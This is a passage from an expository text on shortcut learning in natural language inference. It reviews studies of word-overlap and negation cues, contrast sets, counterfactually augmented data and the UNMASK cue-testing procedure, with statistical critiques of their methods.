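HANS contains only hypotheses made entirely of words from the premise. Rajaee and colleagues tested other levels of overlap by running MNLI-trained models on all of SNLI, with its labels merged into two. They defined overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of their seven levels.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
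| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All words | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The strong preference for "entailment" nearly disappears once the hypothesis contains a word that isn't in the premise. At low overlap the models tend to predict non-entailment and miss many entailments, such as the one from "A couple sits in the grass" to "People are outside". Three methods for reducing bias, including product of experts, improved accuracy on non-entailments with full overlap but not on entailments with low overlap, a failure that testing only on HANS would have missed.

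Rajaee and colleagues call this a reverse bias, but part of the effect could occur because these examples are harder. When the two sentences share few words, the model has to know facts such as that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors. Accuracy on entailments is also slightly higher with no overlap than with a little, which would be surprising if low overlap itself caused the errors. A better test would keep the inference the same and vary only the wording, which requires editing individual examples.

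### A fine-tuned Llama model

Researchers still use HANS to test models newer and larger than BERT that they have trained on MNLI. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to do NLI. They then trained it further on examples written by a second Llama 2 that had learned to imitate MNLI. They expected the artificial examples to exaggerate the overlap cue and lower the model's score on HANS.

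Hypotheses made only of words from the premise are more common in the artificial data, where they appear in 1.5% of examples, compared with 0.6% in MNLI. But this cue is barely more reliable there, since 92% of the artificial examples that contain it are entailments, compared with 90% in MNLI. Adding the artificial data lowered accuracy on HANS in some settings but not in others. Extra MNLI data usually helped more, or did less harm, than the same amount of artificial data.

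As a check, they picked artificial training examples so that every entailment had full overlap and no other example did. Training on these examples drove accuracy on the non-entailed overlap examples towards zero. A model far larger than BERT still adopts the overlap shortcut if the cue is perfectly reliable in its training data.

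## Editing examples so that the correct label changes

HANS and PAWS each test a cue that researchers already suspected. Someone who doesn't know which cues a model uses can instead edit an ordinary test example slightly so that a different label becomes correct. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", but changing "field" to "gym" makes the pair a contradiction. "Animal" and "outdoors" are strong cues for entailment in SNLI. The hypothesis stays the same, so a model that relies on such words will answer "entailment" for both pairs and get the edited one wrong.

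### Contrast sets

A year before the paper on competency problems, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the makers of every dataset edit some of its test examples in this way. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. The paper's rules are as follows.

1. The dataset's makers do the editing, because crowd workers may not understand what the dataset should test.
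2. They first list the abilities they care about, then sample test examples and edit each one with that list in mind.
3. The edits are small, so that any cues in the original stay in place, and they don't add new kinds of difficulty.
4. The editors don't look at a model's answers while they work, since that would steer them towards the weaknesses of one model.
5. The model doesn't train on edited examples.

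An edit usually took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, none of them for NLI, and on each they tested a model that was at or near the best of its time. The scores are percentages, though the measure varies between datasets. The group size is an average and includes the original example.

| Dataset and task | Group size | Original | Edited | Consistency |
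| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 3.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 2 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 2.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: what does a prepositional phrase belong to? | 2 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 2 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 2.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
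| Quoref: questions that need pronouns resolved | 2.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a stated cause to a new case | 2 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a paragraph | 5.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 2 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

To check whether the edited examples were harder, researchers who hadn't written the edits answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions for each of four datasets. Their scores were lower on the edited versions by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM and 3.0 on ROPES, much smaller drops than the models'. On Quoref their scores fell 6.8 points and the model's fell 15.1, so extra difficulty may explain nearly half of the model's drop.

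A good score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad one, because nobody can write every possible edit of an example. A model that handles three edits may still fail on a fourth.

### Consistency

Consistency is the share of groups in which the model answers every member correctly. If $c_i$ is 1 when the model gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise, then for $m$ groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\;\prod_{i \in G_j} c_i.$$

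A test set of ten groups, each with one original and four edits, has 50 examples. A model that makes one mistake in each of eight groups gets 42 examples right, an accuracy of 84%, but its consistency, the share of groups without a mistake, is only 20%. If the same eight mistakes all fell in two groups, consistency would be 80%. If they were spread at random, it would be about $0.84^5 \approx 42\%$.

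A model has more chances to fail in a larger group, so consistency is only comparable between groups of similar size. BoolQ's 59.0% is high for groups of nearly six examples. If errors were spread at random, it would be below 20%.

For pairs, the three scores also show how the model fails. The UD English pairs test whether a parser, a program that analyses grammar, attaches a phrase to the right word. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders" the last phrase belongs to "talks", and in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both sentences right in 17.3% of pairs. The other two scores imply that it got exactly one right in $64.7 + 46.0 - 2 \times 17.3 \approx 76\%$ of pairs and neither in about 7%. A parser that ignored the phrase and gave both sentences the same structure would get exactly one right every time, so this one seems to ignore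 the phrase most of the time.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used label-changing edits for training as well as testing. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.65 per edit to rewrite a text so that a given new label applied. Workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The original and edited texts together make up the counterfactually augmented data.

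For film reviews, workers edited 2,440 reviews to make positive ones negative and negative ones positive. For each of 2,500 SNLI pairs, some workers rewrote only the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and others rewrote only the premise, so each original pair has four edited versions. Three new workers checked each edited pair, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data.

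Models trained on one version of the reviews did worse on the other. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on originals and 51.0% on edited reviews, about what guessing would give. Trained on the edited reviews, it scored 91.2% on edited ones and 58.3% on originals. The classifier trained on originals had learned that words like "horror" predict a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. Workers didn't change such words, so in the edited reviews they appear with the opposite label. When the training data included both versions, these words no longer predicted the label, and the classifier scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. BERT's accuracy fell much less when it was trained on one version and tested on the other, by about 5 points in one direction and 10 in the other.

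On SNLI, BERT had more trouble. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,700 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300, originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
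| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Editing the premise is a stricter test than editing the hypothesis, because a classifier that sees only hypotheses gives the same answer before and after the edit. Each hypothesis appears twice in the edited-premise set, once with each of the two labels it didn't have originally. If the classifier was right about the original, it is wrong about both edits, and if it was wrong, it is right about one of them, so an accuracy of $a$ on the originals becomes $(1-a)/2$ on the edits. A classifier trained on all of SNLI's hypotheses scored 69.0% on the originals, which predicts 15.5% on the edits, and its actual score was 15.4%.

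The same classifier scored 53.2% on the edited hypotheses, far above the majority baseline of 34.6%. The workers who rewrote hypotheses to fit a label evidently left many of the same cues as SNLI's original writers.

### Do the edits isolate the cause of the label?

If workers change only the words they must, those words should determine the label and the rest should be irrelevant. Kaushik and colleagues tested part of this by deleting the edited words from the training reviews. The remaining text could have belonged to a positive or a negative review, yet a neural network trained on it scored 60.2% on intact reviews. The remaining text therefore seems to contain spurious cues, although BERT scored 49.2% in the same test.

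But the words one worker leaves alone can matter too, because there are usually many ways to change a label and each worker picks one. Two workers edited each review, and both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed. In the longest reviews, the overlap was 16%.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) illustrates the consequence with two reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring". A worker changes the first to "The book is not good" and the second to "The movie is fascinating". Before the edits, a naive Bayes classifier treats both "book" and "good" as signs of a positive review. Afterwards, each word appears once with each label, so the classifier correctly ignores "book" but also ignores "good".

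An edited word may also be a spurious cue itself, as negation often is. "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", but "I don't love cats" is neutral towards it.

### From edited SNLI to MNLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the edits help a model on a different corpus. They trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 original and edited SNLI pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested it on MNLI. The model did better when trained on the edited data than on the originals alone, but no better than when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. If an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example, as earlier research they cite suggests, editing has no advantage over collecting new examples for this purpose.

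A likely reason is that edits repeat most of the text they start from. The edited training set had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, got a similar result. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited SNLI data and 59.7% after training on ordinary SNLI data. The edits hurt RoBERTa, the stronger model, which scored 70.0% with the edited data and 73.8% with the ordinary data. The edits helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

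To find out why, they sorted the edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing a word or changing a number. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Training on insertions raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on replaced words from 75.2% to 67.8% and on edits involving negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. As with "good" in the invented reviews, the model stops using whatever the editors happened not to change. Mixing more types of edit, with the total fixed at 1,400 examples, improved accuracy on MNLI.

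Edited reviews did transfer better. With equal amounts of training data, BERT trained on original and edited film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained only on originals. It also gained about four points on both Yelp reviews and tweets. The difference from SNLI may come from where the cues originate. Film reviewers didn't use the word "horror" to fit a label, and editing breaks its link with negative reviews. In SNLI, the cues come from people writing text to fit a label, and the editors did the same.

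### How editing strengthened old cues

The effect shows up in two familiar cues, negation and word overlap. He gives the share of each label before and after editing.

| SNLI examples with the cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation in the hypothesis, originals | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Negation in the hypothesis, edited data | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Over 90% word overlap, originals | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
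| Over 90% word overlap, edited data | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The limited variety of the workers' edits can explain this. A change in the overall mix of labels can't, because workers had to turn equal numbers of examples into each label. Inserting a negation is still a quick way to make a contradiction, and "no" is among the ten words that workers inserted most often when turning entailed hypotheses into contradictions. Negation offers no equally quick way to make a neutral sentence.

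The edits probably strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment in a similar way. If the premise is "A boy in a red shirt kicks a ball", a worker can turn the neutral hypothesis "A boy kicks a ball to his brother" into an entailment by deleting the last three words. Every remaining word is in the premise. To turn "A boy kicks a ball" into a contradiction, the worker might replace "kicks" with "throws", which lowers the overlap to 80% and takes the example out of the high-overlap group.

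Models trained on the edited data learned its stronger negation cue. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI examples that have a negation in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI data and 55.7% after training on edited data. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true", accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary data and 49.6% with edited data. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on the edited data did worse on this stress test than models trained on only the 1,700 originals it contains, so adding 6,600 edits made the models less robust to negation.

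Looser instructions might produce more varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to film reviews. In some settings, the edited reviews were better training data than reviews edited by people.

### Edits written by language models

Newer language models can produce thousands of edits cheaply. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 edits of SNLI examples by Gemini 1.5 Pro, covering all six possible changes of label. In a manual review of a tenth of the edits, the quality was judged consistently high.

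Other checks have been less encouraging. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 people to label edits by five models, each used with two prompting methods. For each of the ten combinations, they measured how often people chose a label other than the original. The rate was 42% to 73% for sentences from film reviews, 62% to 87% for news topics, and 100% for SNLI.

That last figure is hard to believe, since a single annotator disagrees with SNLI's gold label on about 11% of ordinary examples. It also counts any change of label as a success, even if the model was meant to write a contradiction and wrote a neutral sentence, so the intended label may be right less often. When Wang and colleagues used language models to label the edits, the rate on SNLI was 14 to 62 points lower. Even the best of these models gave rates that differed from those based on human labels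 by 23 points on average across the datasets, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the edits.

Some papers count an edit as successful if it changes a model's answer, whether or not the correct label changes. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) does this with SNLI examples and a BERT classifier. Existing methods changed the classifier's answer for 17% to 53% of examples, and repeated attempts with feedback changed it for 44% to 83%. Such edits can help explain what BERT responds to, but they would make a bad test of it, because a cue could change BERT's answer while the correct label stayed the same.

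In studies where people checked the edits directly, about nine in ten had the intended effect. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to edit research papers so that their reasoning became unsound. Annotators found that 90.2% of 92 edits did this, though only 79.4% were minimal. *UNMASK* (2026) instead aimed to remove a cue and keep the label, and a reviewer found that the label was unchanged in 45 of 50 NLI edits.

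If each edit has a 10% chance of a wrong label, a perfect model has a consistency of 90% on pairs, which is tolerable, but only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ on groups with four edits. Anyone reporting consistency on machine-written edits should therefore have people label a sample and report how often their labels match the intended ones.

Checking edits also helps when they are used for training. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) deals with opinions about one aspect of a product or service, such as a restaurant's food. Adding edits from a plain prompt to the training data raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, while adding edits that had passed validation raised it to 74.6%.

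### Edited pairs or a challenge set

Edited pairs are the better choice when nobody knows which cue to look for, or when unusual sentences could explain a low score. On HANS, BERT was right on 99.2% of entailments and 12.9% of non-entailments. On MNLI's own high-overlap examples, it was right on 96.4% and 82.5%. Part of BERT's failure on HANS may therefore come from constructions that were rare in its training data. (The MNLI examples may also be easier because a negation in the premise reveals many of the answers.) In an edited pair, the original serves as a control because it shares its style and most of its words with the edited version.

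A challenge set is better for measuring one known cue precisely. Templates produce thousands of labelled examples with little effort, and they can cover constructions that are rare in ordinary test data, such as sentences with the subject and object swapped.

How to edit an NLI pair depends on the suspected cue. To test for cues in the hypothesis, researchers should edit only the premise, because no rule based on the hypothesis alone can then label both versions correctly. To test for word overlap, the edits should change the label but keep the overlap about the same. To test for negation, some edits should produce an entailed hypothesis that contains "not". If every added "not" produces a contradiction, a model that relies on the word will still label the edited pairs correctly.

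## Explaining a model's errors and testing whether a cue causes them

Edited examples can show that a model makes errors without showing which cue causes them. Comparing the inputs a model gets right with those it gets wrong can suggest a cue. This comparison only shows that the cue correlates with the errors, so the next step is to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes.

### An explanation that points the wrong way

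In 2023, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned one model on MNLI and another on SNLI, then compared their answers on MNLI. Corpus A contained the inputs that only the MNLI-trained model got right, and corpus B contained those that only the SNLI-trained model got right. Their D5 system, which proposes and checks descriptions, found that inputs in corpus B more often had an informal tone. Based on human ratings, this difference had a validity of 0.08 (p = 0.002).

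They suggest that the MNLI-trained model did better on informal inputs because MNLI covers more genres, and therefore more informal speech. But that would put the informal inputs in corpus A, and the paper places them in corpus B. Its tables can't resolve the conflict, because they list every finding with a positive validity and don't show which corpus has more of the feature. Either the text names the wrong corpus or the explanation is wrong.

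The mismatch is easy to miss because the explanation sounds plausible. The printed result is just as easy to explain. Telephone transcripts are full of false starts, so their labels may be more debatable, and luck may decide more often which model is right. An explanation adds no evidence if the opposite result could have been explained equally well. It has to predict something new. For example, if MNLI's informal training data made the difference, a model trained on MNLI without the telephone conversations should lose much of its advantage on informal text.

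Even if the printed direction is right, the SNLI-trained model may not be better on informal text. Suppose that out of 1,000 MNLI inputs, 130 are in corpus A and 40 are in corpus B, a difference of 9 percentage points, which is about the gap between RoBERTa-base trained on MNLI and on SNLI. If 20% of corpus A and 28% of corpus B are informal, the MNLI-trained model is right on 26 of the informal disagreements and the SNLI-trained model on 11. For the other disagreements, the counts are 104 and 29. The MNLI-trained model is ahead on both, but by a smaller ratio on informal text.

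Zhong and colleagues also compared GPT-3 Curie with Tk-Instruct on deciding whether an argument supports or undermines a claim, using only arguments whose correct label was "undermining". The arguments that only Tk-Instruct got right used positive or uplifting language more often than those that only Curie got right, with a validity of 0.12. This may be because Curie treated "undermining" as meaning "negative in tone". If so, it should also tend to label supporting arguments as undermining when their language is negative, which could be tested on the supporting arguments left out of this comparison.

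### How much disagreement is chance

Two copies of the same model, trained with different random seeds, also disagree on some inputs. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) warns that this makes predictions on single examples noisy. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers pretrained 10 models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which let them estimate how often models of a given size get an example right. They concluded that larger models are better on average but do worse on some examples.

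The same idea gives a control for right/wrong pairs. Let $p$ be the probability that a newly trained copy of the MNLI model gets a given example right, and $q$ the same probability for the SNLI model. With one copy of each, the example enters corpus A with probability $p(1-q)$ and corpus B with probability $q(1-p)$. If both models get it right 60% of the time, both probabilities are 24%, even though the models don't differ on that example.

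Say that two copies disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. The expected disagreement between the two kinds of model is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(1-q) + q(1-p)\,].$$

Two copies of the MNLI model disagree on an example with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two copies of the SNLI model with probability $2q(1-q)$. The average of these is the seed noise,

$$N = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,],$$

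and subtracting it leaves

$$D - N = \mathbb{E}\,[(p-q)^2].$$

A researcher who trains each model twice can measure how much of the disagreement exceeds the noise from retraining. In the invented example, the two models disagree on 17% of inputs. If two MNLI copies disagree on 8% and two SNLI copies on 12%, then $N$ is 10%. Retraining alone would produce about three fifths as much disagreement as there is between the MNLI and SNLI models.

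With five copies of each model, one can keep only the clearer cases. An example might enter corpus A only if at least four MNLI copies get it right and at most one SNLI copy does. If each copy has a 50% chance of getting an example right, that example has a 3.5% chance of entering corpus A, compared with 25% with one copy of each model.

Another useful check is to run D5 on a right/wrong pair built from two copies of the same model that differ only by seed. Any difference it finds is noise. For the informal inputs, one could also compare the examples that copies of one model disagree on to those they agree on. If the examples they disagree on are more informal, luck may explain the original finding.

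Fine-tuning with several seeds is enough to study how training on MNLI or SNLI affects one pretrained model. A claim about BERT and RoBERTa in general also requires several separately pretrained copies of each, because a difference might be specific to the commonly used copy.

### Ten messages with links

A difference that survives these controls is still a correlation. For instance, informal inputs may also be shorter or come from one genre. Showing that a model relies on a cue requires an intervention, which means changing the cue without changing the correct label. Reliance is how much the model's prediction then changes.

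Zhong and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in 2022, after their system reported that spam text messages contain more links than other messages. They gave ten of their own messages about research, all with links, to a RoBERTa-large classifier that was 99% accurate on the spam dataset. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after they removed the links.

Each message serves as its own control, and its correct label stays the same because it isn't spam with or without a link. The classifier changed its answer for all ten messages, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would do so for at least 74% of similar messages. This is weaker than the paper's claim that models trained on this dataset always treat links as spam.

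Removing a link also shortens the message and deletes a string of unusual characters. Replacing the link with a made-up string of the same length would show whether the link itself matters.

### Cues written as code

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published *UNMASK*, which turns this kind of test into a procedure for finding and confirming many cues. They applied it to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models trained on MNLI, starting from 5,000 training examples split evenly across the labels.

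GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a description and as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if necessary. Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced the 625 proposals to 172.

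Like word counts, code takes little compute to run and is exactly reproducible. In a separate test of ten simple patterns, Qwen3-32B's judgements matched the code's 93.9% of the time overall, but 84.8% of the time for patterns that combined conditions or involved negation. But code can't express cues such as tone or topic, which D5 can describe.

The next step is to test whether each pattern predicts a label. As before, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of examples with the cue that do and don't have the label, and $c$ and $d$ the same numbers for examples without the cue. With $n$ examples in total, Fisher's exact test uses

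$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{a+b}{a}\binom{c+d}{c}}{\binom{n}{a+c}},$$

which is the probability of this table if the labels were shuffled at random. The p-value adds up the probabilities of all tables at least as extreme. Unlike the z-statistic, the test also works when the counts are very small.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on 70% of the examples with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, then repeated it on the other 30%. A cue had to be significant both times, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They also dropped cues that were nearly universal or predicted the label poorly, grouped cues that tend to occur together, and kept the ten with the highest scores.

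A rare cue's odds ratio is imprecise even when the finding replicates. The largest odds ratio, 10.01, is for pairs with a word like "every" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis. The second set has about 500 contradictions, 1% of which contain this cue, and 83% of the pairs with the cue are contradictions. That means only about six pairs have the cue, and five of them are contradictions. One more pair with the cue but a different label would halve the odds ratio.

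### Where the cue contradicts the label

The procedure now turns from the dataset to the model. It looks at examples that contain the cue but don't have the label $y_k$ that usually goes with it, and measures how often the model predicts that label anyway:

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = y_k \mid \text{cue present},\; y \neq y_k).$$

It then tests whether this rate is higher than the rate for examples without the cue. Suppose a model is tested on pairs that aren't contradictions. It calls 30 of the 200 pairs with a negation in the hypothesis contradictions (15%), and 100 of the 2,000 pairs without one (5%). The difference has a z of about 5.7.

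All ten cues passed this test for both models, but the rate could be higher for some other reason. For example, neutral pairs that contain a negation may be harder. This test alone would suggest that RoBERTa uses all ten cues, but the next test confirmed only six.

### Removing the cue

GPT-4o edits examples that contain the cue to remove it without changing the correct label. The code checks that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited pair without being given the expected label, and rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.

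For each accepted edit, the procedure compares the probability that the model gives to the label $y_k$ before and after:

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x_{\text{original}}).$$

If the model relies on the cue, $\Delta p$ should be negative on average. A paired t-test divides the average by its standard error. The procedure confirms a cue if the average is below −3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

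The average changes in the table cover three training runs and appear to be BERT's, while the t-values come from one run of each model.

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change (points) | t, BERT | t, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | −4.84 | −4.84 |
| Over 50% word overlap | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | −4.52 | −4.20 |
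| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | −3.85 | −3.53 |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | −5.75 | −4.24 |
| Word like "never" in only one text | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | −4.53 | −2.71 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | −4.16 | −3.02 |
| "Is" or "there" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | −3.13 | −0.11 |
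| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | −3.39 | −1.67 |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | −2.81 | −1.38 |
| "Every" in premise, "never" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | −1.64 | −1.52 |

The procedure confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and the first six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three runs. The strength of a cue in the dataset was a poor guide to its effect. Word overlap has some of the lowest odds ratios but the largest effects. (For the first cue, the two models' t-values and p-values are identical to every printed digit, which may be a copying error.)

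These cues are mostly variants of word overlap, negation and hypothesis length, all known from earlier work.

It is undecided whether BERT uses the last cue, because the test that failed to confirm it had only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The average change of −7.4 points is about as large as negation's, and the standardised effect (t divided by the square root of the number of pairs) is 0.32, slightly larger than negation's 0.28. An 80% chance of confirming an effect of that size would require about 120 pairs.

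Ravuru and Srivastava also call RoBERTa immune to the three cues that they confirmed only for BERT. This is convincing for the first cue, with a t of −0.11, but less so for the other two, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. Both models received the same edits, so it would be easy to subtract one model's $\Delta p$ from the other's for each edit and test the difference directly. The three training runs also share these edits, so a bad edit affects all of them and they don't provide three independent confirmations.

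### What else the edits change

Removing word overlap takes more editing than removing a link from a message. GPT-4o may have to reword most of a sentence to leave at most two shared words, counting words like "the" and "is". The new words can make the inference harder, which would lower the probability of the correct label even if the tested model had no overlap shortcut.

The choice of examples makes this problem worse, because the edits start from training examples that have the label the cue suggests. The model has probably learned the labels of the originals, but the edited versions are new to it, so almost any edit could lower the probability being measured.

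A control edit would help. GPT-4o could change about as many words in the same examples but leave the cue in place, giving

$$\text{effect of the cue} \approx \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{cue removed}} - \overline{\Delta p}_{\text{cue kept}}.$$

If removing the cue lowered the probability by 11 points and a control edit lowered it by 4, only about 7 points of the drop would be due to the cue. A further check would be to add the cue to examples that lack it, which should raise the probability.

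When an example contains several cues, the procedure removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each cue contributes. They ran a stricter test on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, by removing one cue at a time. Interjections had passed when GPT-4o removed them along with other cues, but they failed for BERT when removed alone.

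The code can also miss part of a cue. In one published example, the premise is that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies this using "neither" and "no one". The edited hypothesis uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The code counts the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT treats "cannot" like the negation words on the list, such edits lead to an underestimate of its reliance on negation.

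### A language model as judge

An edit is only useful if the correct label stays the same, and the procedure relies on Qwen3-32B to judge this. On 1,350 NLI examples from ChaosNLI, Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators 80.3% of the time. This is probably a worst case, because ChaosNLI consists of examples on which people disagree. In the direct check of 50 accepted NLI edits, a reviewer found five that had changed the label in subtle ways, such as by replacing "never" with "rarely".

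Even a few failures matter, because they all bias the result in the same direction. The errors turned entailments and contradictions into neutral pairs. If this happened to a tenth of the contradictions, and a model correctly lowered its probability of contradiction from 90% to 10% for those pairs, they alone would lower the average probability by $0.1 \times 80 = 8$ points, as much as the whole measured effect of negation. The true contribution is probably smaller, since Ravuru and Srivastava describe all five failures as borderline, but 50 edits are too few to rule out a large one.

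The table has at most 1,328 edited pairs, so people could label all of them in a few days. Recomputing the effects without the edits that changed the label would remove most of this doubt.

### No confirmed cues for sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. The procedure found ten cues in each, mostly words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five cues in SST-2 and eight in IMDb occurred often enough to test, and none of them passed. The average change was −0.26 points for SST-2 and −0.67 points for IMDb.

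This is useful evidence that editing a training example doesn't always lower the probability of its label, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores the word "excellent". IMDb reviews average 231 words, and the edited review has to remain positive, so other words must still express a favourable opinion. BERT could therefore use "excellent" whenever it appears and still be almost as confident without it. The test also used only one training run.

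The paper's explanation is that sentiment words are part of what the task measures, so the model isn't using a shortcut. But derogatory words such as "idiot" are also part of what a toxicity classifier should notice, and testing them on CivilComments produced the largest effect, a 66.8-point drop in BERT's probability of "toxic". So the test can also confirm that a model relies on words it is right to use.

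### Gains on HANS

If the confirmed cues matter, training a model to rely on them less should improve its accuracy on examples where they mislead it. Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues to retrain both models and tested them on HANS, where sentence pairs with high word overlap are often non-entailment. Their best method combined product of experts with weights that balance each cue against the labels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy, in per cent, over three training runs.

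| | Ordinary training | Retrained | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, all of HANS | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 12.6 |
| BERT, non-entailed overlap examples | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 46.0 |
| RoBERTa, all of HANS | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa, non-entailed overlap examples | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 9.7 |

BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. Its overall gain on HANS is probably real, but with only three runs, a 95% interval for it goes from roughly 3 to 22 points. Accuracy varies most on the overlap examples, as in earlier experiments. With plain product of experts, BERT scored 51%, 75% and 37% on them in the three runs.

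Some of the improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed examples, so the paper's reported averages imply that BERT's accuracy on entailed examples fell from about 99% to 94%, although the paper says that accuracy on these examples stayed above 97% for nearly every method. Accuracy on non-entailed examples rose from about 5% to 37%, so there was still a large net gain.

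The gain is weak evidence for the particular list of cues. With plain product of experts, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS using the ten cues and 60.5% using the ten words that best predict the labels by PMI. Simple word counts therefore produced about 70% of the gain, though the word-count score comes from only one run.

A model can also replace one shortcut with another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six datasets, each with two artificial cues, and trained BERT to avoid only one of the cues. In one task, BERT had to tell whether two sentences differed by a synonym or an antonym. The cue BERT was trained to avoid was a particular word, and the other was whether the sentences began with the same phrase.

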